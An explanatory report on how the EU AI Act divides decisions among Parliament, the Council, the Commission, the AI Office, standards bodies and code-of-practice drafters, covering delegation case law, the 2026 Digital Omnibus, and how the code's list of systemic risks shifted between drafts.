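# Who decides what under the EU AI Act: legislators, the Commission and expert bodies

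## The institutions, the instruments and the law they share

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sets rules for companies and public bodies that develop or use AI in the EU. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, lists several aims: a better-functioning internal market, the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy AI", a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and support for innovation.

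These aims can conflict. For example, a stricter test for hiring software protects applicants but costs the software's makers money, so someone has to decide how strict the test should be. Elected legislators settled some of these conflicts in the Act and left others to the European Commission, the drafters of a voluntary code, technical standards bodies and the AI companies.

### Who makes EU law

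The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The EU's legislators are the European Parliament, whose members EU citizens elect, and the Council, where ministers of the 27 member states sit. Both must agree on the text before a law like the AI Act can pass.

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021. According to European Sources Online, the Council adopted its negotiating position in December 2022 and Parliament followed in June 2023. The two sides reached an informal deal on 9 December 2023 and held their formal votes in March and May 2024. As the law firm CMS notes in *EU AI Act*, the Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states. National parliaments do not have to turn it into national law first.

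### What the Act regulates

Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished applications such as a program that ranks job applicants. The duties increase with the potential harm. At the highest level of risk, the legislators banned nine practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists them, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases.

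High-risk systems are the next tier below the banned ones, and companies may sell them only if the systems meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs or deciding who gets a loan. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products that fall under Annex I, such as medical devices, which EU law already regulates. A further group carries only transparency duties, such as marking synthetic images as synthetic, and the rest carry almost no duties.

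The Act also covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and serve as the base for many products. The model is the trained network, and a chatbot that runs on it is a system. Whoever develops a model or system and places it on the EU market is its provider. All providers of general-purpose models have some duties, such as publishing a summary of the content they used for training. The legislators associated the most capable models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk that can spread across the EU. Providers of these models must also notify the Commission, then assess and reduce the risk.

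Enforcement is split the same way. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, describes a hybrid in which national authorities police AI systems and the Commission alone polices general-purpose models. National enforcement started slowly. Governments had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states.

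The 2026 amendment then moved part of the national authorities' role to the Commission. Under the new Article 75, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, the Commission has sole charge of systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, such as a chatbot from the firm that trained its underlying model. It also has sole charge of AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. The same-company rule has exceptions, including systems for the courts and for critical infrastructure.

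### The instruments, in order of authority

The Act is the top layer. Five further instruments fill it in, and the table ranks all six by legal authority.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Does it bind? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation (the Act) | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | Yes | Parliament or the Council, by refusing to adopt it |
| Delegated act | The Commission, after consulting member-state experts | Yes | Parliament or the Council, each on its own |
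| Implementing act | The Commission | Yes | A committee of member states, by qualified majority |
| Guidelines | The Commission, with the AI Board involved | No | Nobody outside the Commission has a veto |
| Code of practice | Drafters whom the AI Office convenes, with providers and others taking part | No, signing is voluntary | The Commission can judge it inadequate |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | No, but following it earns a legal presumption of compliance | The Commission, by withholding the reference in the Official Journal |

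A delegated act can supplement the Act or amend its "non-essential" parts, a limit set by the EU treaties. The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the rules for using this power. After the Commission adopts a delegated act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object and the Council needs a qualified majority, according to the Council of the European Union. Either institution can also revoke the power at any time, but delegated acts already in force remain valid. The power lasts five years, initially until the summer of 2029, and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension. Inaction by both institutions therefore favours the Commission, because each act takes effect and the power to adopt more is extended.

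Implementing acts set uniform conditions for applying a law and cannot change the law. Parliament has much less say over them. In the procedure that gives member states most control, each draft goes to a committee with one representative per country. The Council of the European Union's *Implementing and delegated acts* defines a qualified majority as 55% of the countries (15 of 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If a qualified majority votes against the draft, the Commission cannot adopt it. If there is no qualified majority for or against, the Commission can usually adopt it, but not if a simple majority of the committee is opposed, the main law rules this out, or the act concerns taxation, financial services or the protection of health or safety. The health and safety exception may well matter for some AI rules. The European Commission's *Comitology* explains that Parliament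 can object only that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers, and that the Commission can keep its text after reviewing the objection.

When the legislators chose between delegated and implementing acts, they also chose who could block the Commission's decisions. The law presumes that a model has the capabilities that bring systemic-risk duties if the amount of computation used to train it exceeds a compute threshold. Changing that threshold takes a delegated act, which Parliament can block. If the code of practice fails, the Commission may impose common rules on model providers by implementing act under *Article 56*, and only the governments' committee could stop those rules.

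Guidelines are the Commission's published interpretation of the law, and courts can disagree with them. Companies mostly follow them anyway, because the Commission also enforces the rules for general-purpose models and the Act requires member states to take the guidelines into account when they set penalties. The Commission has issued guidelines on the prohibited practices, on what counts as an AI system and, in July 2025, on which companies must meet the obligations for general-purpose models.

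The code of practice, also from July 2025, sets out how providers of general-purpose models can show that they comply. A separate code on marking AI-generated content followed in June 2026, according to a Portuguese government list, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*. Until July 2026 the Commission could have approved a code by implementing act and given it "general validity" across the EU. The legislators removed that power in the 2026 amendment because, according to the preamble on EUR-Lex, codes have "limited legal effect" and so do not need formal approval. A provider may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

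Harmonised standards, last in the table, have a stronger effect than the code or the guidelines. They turn a requirement such as "appropriate accuracy" into technical specifications. Once the Commission has checked a standard against the Act and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity. This means the authorities must treat the system as compliant, as far as the standard covers the requirement, unless they can show otherwise. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this "shifts the regulatory burden of proof on public authorities". The wording of Article 40, in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 40*, would also allow such standards for general-purpose models, but those now being drafted are for high-risk systems.

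### The bodies around the Commission

Five names recur in the Act's machinery.

- The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and, since the amendment, some AI systems. It is a part of the Commission and has no separate legal identity; under the definition that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, every mention of the Office in the Act counts as a mention of the Commission.
- The AI Board brings together one representative per member state and advises the Commission and national authorities.
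- The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and can warn it about systemic risks.
- The advisory forum gathers people from industry, start-ups, civil society and academia, along with EU agencies such as the Agency for Fundamental Rights, to advise the Board and the Commission.
- The standards bodies are CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, private organisations that write European technical standards. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in 2021, and experts join it through their national standards body.

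The Commission picks the members of the panel. It appointed the panel and the forum for two-year terms on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), ten months after the first duties for models took effect.

The AI Office is the only one of these bodies that can investigate or fine a company, and it is also the least independent. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "quasi-agency" because it has some freedom in its daily work but sits inside a Commission department, under the Commission's political leadership.

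### The timetable, and the amendment that changed it

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply at different times. The first eight prohibitions took effect in February 2025. The duties for general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise breaches until its enforcement powers over models began on 2 August 2026.

Since that day the Commission can demand information, access a model to test it, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and keeps the formal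 powers, including fines, for cases where talking is not enough. The Commission also reports that most relevant providers have signed the code.

The duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III were also due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council decided on 29 June, and the amending law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. It moves the start date to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products.

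The legislators explained in the preamble that they moved the date because the technical standards and official guidance were late and many member states had not set up their authorities. The standards are voluntary on paper, but a delay in the private committees that write them helped to move a date that Parliament and the Council had written into law.

The Omnibus also added a ninth prohibition, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It applies from 2 December 2026. The Omnibus also gave the Commission new powers to adopt delegated acts, including one to lift particular high-risk requirements where other product law protects people equally well.

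### Value judgments

A value judgment is a decision on which people could still disagree after agreeing on all the facts, because they weigh harms, benefits or rights differently. When a town sets a speed limit, for example, engineers can estimate how many people will die on the road at 50, 70 or 90 kilometres an hour, and how much time drivers will save. Even if everyone accepts those estimates, the town still has to decide how many deaths are too many for the time saved. More measurement can't settle that question, and an engineer's opinion on it counts for no more than anyone else's.

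The new prohibition on sexual images contains judgments of this kind at two levels. Parliament and the Council weighed the dignity and privacy of victims against freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. They decided to ban realistic depictions of identifiable people without their consent, but not cartoons. That judgment is written into the law, and voters can hold those who made it to account.

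But the ban also covers image generators built for ordinary purposes, if abuse is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. Engineers can measure how often a generator's filters fail, but measurement can't settle whether one failure in a thousand attempts is low enough, or one in a million. The legislators did not set a number, so the provider will judge first, when it decides to release the product, and the AI Office or a national authority may later disagree.

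Many of the powers the legislators delegated involve no value judgement. The Omnibus lets the Commission update, by delegated act, a list of codes that describe which types of AI system a testing body is competent to assess. People who agree on the facts are unlikely to disagree about that list for long. The power to switch off high-risk requirements can involve a value judgement. To use it, the Commission must find that a different law gives an "equivalent or higher level of protection of health, safety or fundamental rights". The two sets of rules may protect different people against different harms, so calling them equivalent can mean deciding how much one harm counts against another. Yet the legislators granted both powers in the same form and described both as affecting only "non-essential elements" of the law.

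A power's name is therefore a poor guide to what its holder decides. For each of the Act's central concepts, from systemic risk to presumption of conformity, we have to ask which value judgments Parliament and the Council made themselves and which they left to others.

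## Which decisions EU law keeps for elected legislators

Under the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the two treaties that serve as the EU's constitution, Parliament and the Council must make some of the decisions in a law themselves. The Court of Justice of the European Union can annul rules made by the wrong body, but it is hard to tell which decisions are reserved for legislators.

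### The treaty rule

Article 290 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) allows the legislators to let the Commission supplement or amend "certain non-essential elements" of a law. The legislators must keep the essential elements in the law itself, and must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of each power they delegate. Chamon (2021), in *The legal framework for delegated and implementing powers*, calls these the essentiality and specificity requirements. Both apply to the legislators when they write the power and to the Commission when it uses it.

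A power can meet one requirement and fail the other. Letting the Commission ban whole types of AI system would give it power over an essential matter, even if the legislators spelled out exactly when and how it could do so. If they let the Commission change the layout of a form "as it sees fit", the power would be too vague, even though the matter is trivial.

Under Article 291, which covers implementing acts, member states normally carry out EU law themselves, and the Commission does so only where the rules have to be uniform. This is why a committee of member states supervises implementing acts, while Parliament and the Council supervise delegated acts. Article 291 doesn't mention essential elements, but the Court has set a stricter limit on implementing acts. Chamon reports that they may not amend or supplement the law, even on non-essential points.

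It is often hard to tell whether a rule supplements a law or only adds detail to it. *Delegation of rulemaking powers to the European Commission post-Lisbon* describes a "grey area" of acts that could fall under either article, and the Court leaves that choice to the legislators. Parliament usually wants delegated acts and the Council implementing acts, so they negotiate the choice for each law.

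### What makes a decision essential

The leading case concerns rules the Council adopted in 2010 for joint sea patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency. The underlying law, the Schengen Borders Code, required guards to patrol the border and apprehend people who crossed illegally. It allowed "additional measures" on surveillance, but only on non-essential points. Under the Council's rules, guards could stop, board, search and seize a ship and take its passengers to a country outside the EU. A second part of the rules, labelled "non-binding guidelines", dealt with rescues and gave priority to landing people in the country they had sailed from.

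Parliament did not use its power to veto these rules, and it did not object to their aims. It went to court because it thought that only a law could contain such rules. The Council replied that the legislators could decide what was essential, and that in the Code they had chosen to settle only the general objectives and methods of surveillance.

In *European Parliament v Council of the European Union* (2012), the Court rejected that argument and annulled all the rules. It held that whether a provision is essential depends on "objective factors amenable to judicial review", and that legislators may not delegate provisions that require political choices. The Court gave two main reasons why the patrol rules required such choices. Writing them meant weighing conflicting interests, and the outcome could make a guard's use of force compulsory, permitted or forbidden. The rules also interfered with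 the passengers' fundamental rights so seriously that the legislators had to be involved. The "guidelines" label made no difference, because the guidelines were part of an operational plan that the patrols had to follow.

The Court's point about conflicting interests is close to the idea of a value judgment. People can agree on how many boats set out and how many passengers drown and still disagree about when a guard may use force.

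However, the Court has never held that all such judgments must stay with the legislators, and its test does little to help decide which ones must. Chamon calls the test tautological: "What is essential is political and what is political is essential." The Court has not listed its objective factors, so lawyers have to infer them from the cases.

- In 2015 the Court let the Council, acting as an executive, draw up the list of countries with which the EU's police agency, Europol, could arrange to exchange data. The list affected people's privacy, but the legislators had set a sufficient framework for it.
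- In 2017 it let the Commission require every member state to set up an independent body to monitor certain transport services. The bodies could only monitor and had no real enforcement powers, so no essential element was at stake.
- Also in 2017, it sided with the manufacturer Dyson over energy labels for vacuum cleaners. The law required the labels to reflect consumption in use, and the Commission had prescribed a test with an empty dust container. The Court held that the Commission had disregarded an essential element of the law.

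Chamon thinks the Dyson case was about specificity, since the Commission had failed to meet the objective of its power. On either reading, a test method that looked like a matter for engineers had undone a decision by the legislators. Together, the cases suggest that the most important factors are how seriously a power interferes with people's rights and how much the legislators had settled before delegating it.

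### Bodies outside the Commission

Article 290 covers only powers given to the Commission. For everyone else, the starting point is a dispute over scrap metal from 1958.

The European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, made steel companies share the extra cost of imported scrap. Two private-law agencies in Brussels calculated what each company owed. When Meroni, an Italian steel business, didn't pay, the Community's executive, the High Authority, ordered it to. The Court annulled the order. According to *Meroni Behind the Scenes* (Patrin, 2021), the Court held that the High Authority could give such agencies only "clearly defined executive powers" that courts could review strictly against objective criteria. Wide discretion would let the agencies' choices replace the High Authority's, which the Court called "an actual transfer of responsibility" (quoted in Patrin's 2021 working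 paper on the case).

Patrin went through the Court's files and found that the contribution rate was much less technical than it looked. Big companies mostly ran the agencies that set it. Meroni argued that the system would drive small firms out of business.

The Court added a second limit in *Romano v INAMI* (1981). A committee of government representatives had made a rule on converting social security benefits between currencies. The Court held that such a committee could not adopt "acts having the force of law". Its decisions might help the offices that paid the benefits, but did not bind those offices or the courts.

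Both limits came under pressure as the EU set up more agencies. A 2012 law allowed one of them, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), to restrict or ban short selling in an emergency. Short sellers sell shares they don't own, hoping the price will fall. The United Kingdom asked the Court to strike down the power, arguing that it gave ESMA very large political discretion. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014) recounts that the Court's adviser on the case saw a need to balance the usefulness of agencies against the danger of "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power".

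The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against the United Kingdom. Its *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014) lists the conditions that persuaded the judges. ESMA could act only against a threat to financial markets or financial stability with cross-border effects, and only if national authorities had done nothing or too little. It had to consult other bodies, consider the harm its measures might do to markets, and review them at least every three months. The Court concluded that the power was precisely delineated and open to judicial review, which satisfied *Meroni*. On *Romano*, the treaties had changed since 1981, and Repasi (2014), in *Assessment of the Judgment of the European Court of Justice*, quotes the Court's finding that they now expressly permit agencies to adopt "acts of general application".

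Deciding whether a market panic is bad enough to justify banning a legal trade is surely at least partly a value judgment. The Court allowed an agency of financial experts to make that judgment because the law specified when it could act, what factors it had to consider and a time limit. Chamon finds the ruling questionable because it let the legislators create a rule-making power outside Articles 290 and 291, partly because of the agency's expertise.

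These cases constrain the AI Act less than one might expect. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so its powers are the Commission's. The scientific panel and the advisory forum only give advice. The cases could still apply to the standards bodies, which are private organisations like the scrap agencies.

### The powers the AI Act delegates

Article 97, as amended in July 2026, lists fourteen powers to adopt delegated acts. The table sorts them by how large a value judgment each one involves.

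| Power | What the Commission can do | Value judgment involved |
|---|---|---|
| Article 7(1) and 7(3) | Add, modify or remove high-risk uses in Annex III | Large: whose harms count as serious enough |
| Article 2(13) | Limit high-risk requirements where product law protects people equally well | Large: whether one kind of protection makes up for another |
| Article 6(6) and 6(7) | Change the conditions under which a listed use escapes high-risk status | Large: which risks are too small to regulate |
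| Article 51(3) | Amend the thresholds for systemic-risk models, including the compute threshold | Large: how much capability justifies extra duties |
| Article 52(4) | Change the criteria for designating a systemic-risk model | Large, for the same reason |
| Article 43(6) | Require outside assessment of more high-risk systems | Moderate: whether extra assurance is worth the cost |
| Article 53(5) | Set methods for measuring things such as training computation and energy use | Small, unless the method changes who has to comply |
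| Articles 11(3) and 53(6) | Update what technical documentation must contain | Small |
| Articles 30(2), 43(5) and 47(5) | Update classification codes, assessment procedures and the declaration of conformity | Very small |

Seven of the fourteen powers therefore involve a large value judgment, although to delegate them the legislators had to treat all fourteen as non-essential.

A fifteenth power is in a different law, the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus took machinery out of the group of products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. Under the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the Commission must instead add "health and safety requirements" for AI in machines to the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They have to reflect the AI Act's requirements, some of which protect fundamental rights, so the Commission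 must work out how to express a safeguard against discrimination as a rule about machine safety. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to these delegated acts instead of three.

### Adding a high-risk use

Annex III covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and migration, and lists specific uses under each. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 7*, the Commission may add a use only if it falls within one of these areas and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least equal to the risk from uses already on the list. The Commission could probably add software that predicts which pupils will drop out of school. But it would take a new law to add a companion chatbot for lonely adults merely because people grow dependent on it, since companionship is not one of the eight areas.

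The Commission makes a value judgment when it compares the risks. A school may give up on a pupil whom the software wrongly flags, and a family may lose a house because a credit-scoring system wrongly rejects its loan application. Researchers can count the errors in both systems, but the Commission can't determine from those counts whether the two harms are equivalent. The legislators supplied criteria for the comparison, such as the system's intended purpose, but didn't specify how much weight each should carry.

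The power to add uses is probably still lawful. As with Europol's list of countries, the legislators set the framework and left the entries to someone else. They decided which areas of life need protection and made their own list of uses the benchmark for serious risk.

Removing a use from the list is harder to defend. Article 7(3) permits it if the use no longer poses a significant risk and the overall level of protection doesn't fall. But police and border authorities apply some of the listed uses to people. Removing one of those would take safeguards away from the sort of encounter that the Court, in the 2012 case, considered serious enough to require a decision by the legislators.

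The Omnibus postponed Article 7 along with the other high-risk rules, so it applies only from 2 December 2027. By then, the Commission's power under Article 7 will have less than two years left in its first five-year term.

### Switching off a requirement

Article 2(13) gives the Commission a new power to lift high-risk requirements where product law protects people equally well. The power covers requirements such as those on risk management, data quality and human oversight, and many of providers' duties. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify which requirements are lifted, for which systems and under what conditions. The legislators wanted to spare manufacturers from doing the same work twice.

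If two laws both require a risk-management file for the same device, dropping one of the files hurts nobody. But suppose the AI Act requires the maker of a diagnostic tool to check its training data for bias, while product law requires strong evidence that the tool works. A tool can work well on average and badly for one group of patients. To call the two protections equivalent, the Commission would have to decide how much average safety can make up for unequal treatment.

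The wording leaves room for trading one kind of protection against another. The legislators wrote "health, safety or fundamental rights", and the "or" might let the Commission find equivalence on safety alone. They also required that a limitation not reduce the "overall level of protection". This constrains the Commission, but it still allows a loss in one area if a gain in another offsets it.

The requirements are surely essential, since they are the main thing the Act does about high-risk AI. The best defence of Article 2(13) is that the legislators decided to limit them, and the Commission only identifies the products for which the conditions hold. However, the article describes the delegated acts as "supplementing" the law, and lifting a requirement for a class of products looks a lot like amending it. Chamon notes that the Court insists on a clear distinction between the two.

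Of the fourteen powers, this is probably the most vulnerable to a legal challenge. The Commission should be safe if it uses the power to remove duplicate paperwork, but an act that drops a check for discrimination in exchange for better product testing might be annulled, as the 2010 patrol rules were.

### Banning a practice

The prohibitions are in Article 5, and none of the fourteen powers lets the Commission change them. It can classify some uses as high-risk, but it can't ban them. It has to keep the prohibitions under review and may propose new ones, which become law only if Parliament and the Council pass them.

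When "nudification" apps spread, the legislators therefore had to act themselves. Besides exempting cartoons and requiring safeguards, they took several decisions that could have gone another way:

- A person who uses an AI system breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making such images, so an accidental result is not an infringement.
- Consent must be explicit and specific to the image.
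- An edit to an existing intimate picture is lawful under the ban if it exposes no more of the body and doesn't change the nature of any sexual activity shown.
- Companies may still develop the technical ability to generate images of this kind. The ban only affects what they release.

This is the easiest of the three cases because it requires weighing fundamental rights on both sides, which is how the Court described a political choice in 2012.

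Such decisions take longer when only the legislators can make them. The Omnibus entered into force eight months after the Commission proposed it, and the ban began to apply four months later. That was quick by EU standards, but anyone these apps targeted in the meantime had to rely on other laws.

### Decisions that the rule does not reach

Article 290 applies when legislators give the Commission power to make binding rules. Guidelines, codes of practice and technical standards aren't formally binding, so issuing them doesn't count as delegation under the treaty, and the essential-elements rule doesn't apply to them directly.

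The 2012 judgment offers one way around this, since the Court considered what the "guidelines" required the patrols to do rather than what they were called. But the patrols had to follow their operational plan, whereas national governments only have to take the Commission's AI guidelines into account when they set penalties. A company may ignore the guidelines if it is prepared to argue its case in court. It would therefore be difficult to persuade a judge that they are in fact binding.

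This gives the Commission two routes to similar results, delegated acts and guidelines. Its first delegated acts under Article 2(13) are due by 2 August 2027. According to the amended text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, it must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how companies should apply the Act alongside product law while "minimising additional burdens". Parliament or the Council can block the delegated acts but not the guidelines. The Commission can't use guidelines to waive a requirement, but it can advise that work done under product law is enough to satisfy one, which leaves the legislators less to veto.

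The member states' committee lost its vote on approving codes of practice in 2026, when the legislators abolished formal approval. The Commission now only has to take "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion before it publishes its own assessment of a code.

Standards bodies look most like the scrap agencies in *Meroni*. They are private, industry takes a large part in their work, and their technical choices can decide how much protection people get. But those agencies set a sum that every company had to pay, whereas a provider may ignore a standard and show compliance in another way. The Commission also decides whether to publish the reference that gives a standard its legal effect. These differences make *Meroni* hard to apply to standards bodies, even though the Court has accepted in other cases that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

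Legislators can also leave a value judgment to others by using an open-ended word, as they did when they required "adequate" safeguards in image generators. This delegates no power to anyone, so Article 290 does not apply. The Court of Justice annulled the 2010 patrol rules because the Council had written down what guards could do to the people on board. If the Borders Code had only required guards to take "appropriate measures" and nobody had written anything more, Parliament would have had no decision to challenge, and each patrol would have decided at sea what was appropriate.

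## What counts as a systemic risk, and who says so

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, so the definition of "systemic risk" determines which dangers they have to look for. Parliament and the Council set that definition in Article 3(65). But companies work from a list of risks in the code of practice, which independent experts drafted and no legislator voted on.

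### The definition

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain.

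Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, calls this definition recursive because the standard rises whenever someone releases a better model. Applying it is mostly factual, since researchers can give two models the same tests and compare the scores.

"Specific to" is harder to interpret. A narrow reading limits systemic risks to those that only the most advanced models pose, while a broad reading also covers risks that weaker models share, as long as the advanced ones pose them on a large scale. Under the narrow reading, a risk could grow and yet stop counting as systemic. This would happen if only the best models could help a terrorist make a pathogen one year, and two years later anyone could download a model that did the same. Under the broad reading, almost any fault in a popular chatbot might count.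 The choice between the readings is a question of legal interpretation, and it determines whose injuries companies have to consider.

Deciding whether an impact is "significant" takes a value judgment. Researchers can count a model's users and estimate how many women get worse medical advice from it than men do, but they can't measure whether that number is significant, and the definition doesn't set a threshold. The definition also requires an impact on the market, so somebody must work out how much a manipulated election or a lost privacy right affects the market.

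Whoever applies the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" has to decide how much evidence to require before acting on a harm that hasn't happened yet, which depends on whether they would rather risk a false alarm or a disaster. "Negative" is easy enough to apply to public health but not to "society as a whole". If a model makes translation almost free and puts most translators out of work, people who agree on those facts will still disagree about whether society is worse off. The definition also lists fundamental rights alongside health and security without ranking them.

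The last phrase takes the least judgment to apply. The value chain runs from the model's developer to the companies that build products on the model, and then to their customers. Engineers can trace how a fault in the model turns up in those products, though they would have to guess how many products count as "at scale".

Carey compares the AI Act's use of "systemic risk" with the term's use in finance, where it means the danger that one failure inside the system brings down the rest. A banking collapse is fairly easy to recognise, but the Act's version also covers models' effects on society, and people disagree about what failure looks like there.

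### From the law to a list

None of the binding articles lists the systemic risks. Article 51 determines which models carry the extra duties, through their capabilities, the compute threshold or a Commission decision, but not which dangers those models pose. In Article 56, the legislators left that question to a code of practice that would identify "the type and nature of the systemic risks at Union level". As a result, Parliament or the Council can veto a change to the compute threshold but not a change to the list of risks.

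Recital 110, a numbered paragraph in the Act's preamble, is the closest the Act comes to a list of systemic risks. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital can't impose a duty by itself. The recital's examples start with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes and discriminatory content. It then lists risks that "international approaches have so far identified", including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, offensive hacking, "unintended issues of control", models that copy themselves, harmful bias and threats to privacy.

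Much of this wording came from outside the EU. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, write that the recital is "intentionally and almost entirely" taken from the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code for AI developers agreed by the G7 governments in 2023. Caroli was in a position to know, because she helped write the Act as a parliamentary staffer.

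### Four versions of the list

The AI Office published the first draft of the code on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. That draft listed six systemic risks, which DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* sets out, and the final version listed four.

| Version | Main list of risks | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination | On the main list |
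| Second draft, open for comment until 15 January 2025 | Cyber offence, CBRN, manipulation, discrimination, loss of human oversight | On the main list, if illegal |
| Third draft, March 2025 | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation | Optional |
| Final code, July 2025 | The same four | Each company considers whether it is systemic |

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) explains how the drafters chose which systemic risks to list. Besides the definition in Article 3(65), they considered whether a harm could arrive quickly, set off other harms, be impossible to reverse, or come from a small number of people or events. They also considered whether international frameworks recognised the risk and whether a model's developer could assess it. These criteria are sensible, but most of them aren't in the statutory definition,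 and those about speed and irreversibility favour sudden disasters. The list still includes discrimination, which usually does its damage slowly, as individual applications are rejected.

In a note added to that draft, the AI Office pointed out that "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that don't sign the code, so the list might belong in the Office's guidelines instead. Moving it there would have made the Commission openly responsible for the choice, but the list stayed in the code.

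Critics already thought the early lists gave too much weight to catastrophic risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital-rights group, argued that the first draft of the code favoured severe risks with little evidence behind them over existing harms to rights. It expected companies to focus on whatever risks the code named. Hugging Face (2024), which runs the main platform on which developers share open AI models, made a similar complaint in *Systemic Risks in the First CoP Draft Comments*.

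The third draft, which CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates to 11 March 2025, went further in the direction they disliked. Discrimination moved to an optional list, where it joined privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure were on the optional list too, so harms to rights weren't the only ones to lose out. (Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, date the downgrading of discrimination to the second draft, but that draft still had it among the compulsory risks.)

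The objections came quickly. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) called risks to fundamental rights a core aspect of the code under the Act. Campaign groups protested in a joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, and the Act's lead negotiators also wrote to her. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, the negotiators argued that a systemic risk can arise simply because very many people use a model, whether or not it has unusual capabilities. The negotiators also cited the 2012 judgment on sea patrols, which requires the essential rules to be in the law itself.

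Lazaro Cabrera and two colleagues understood the drafters to be saying that risks to rights mostly do not stem from high-impact capabilities. The three also describe a workshop where a participant, anonymous under the meeting's rules, spoke of reducing the requirements so that Europe wouldn't miss out on AI innovation. That reason concerns innovation rather than the source of the risks, and we know of it only from opponents of the draft.

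The chairs gave their legal view in a statement published with the final code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. They said the "core component" of the definition of systemic risk is that the risk must be specific to capabilities at or beyond those of the most advanced models. They also urged the Commission to announce that it would apply the duties only to such risks, which suggests that the Act had not settled the point.

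### What the final code requires

As a compromise, the final text requires every signatory to assess the four specified risks for every model that falls under the systemic-risk duties. Each company also draws up its own list of other risks that might be systemic, using examples from an appendix. These include risks to non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health and democratic processes, as well as concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. The company then analyses each risk on its list and decides which ones meet the definition.

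A company can't skip assessing discrimination under these rules, as it could have under the third draft. But it can conclude from the evidence that the risk isn't specific enough to advanced capabilities, or that its impact isn't significant. The company that would have to pay for the extra testing therefore makes the first value judgment about whether it is necessary. The AI Office can disagree. The code also gives the Act's own definition priority over any competing reading, so the Court of Justice could eventually adopt the broad reading of that definition.

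The final version of the code still treats some systemic risks differently from others. For the four specified risks, a signatory has to define measurable levels of capability at which it will act, but for other risks it may use different criteria if such levels don't suit. Torchio and Goodger are therefore too generous when they welcome it for no longer sorting systemic risks into tiers. They themselves want discrimination added to the appendix when the code comes up for review, by 2027 at the latest.

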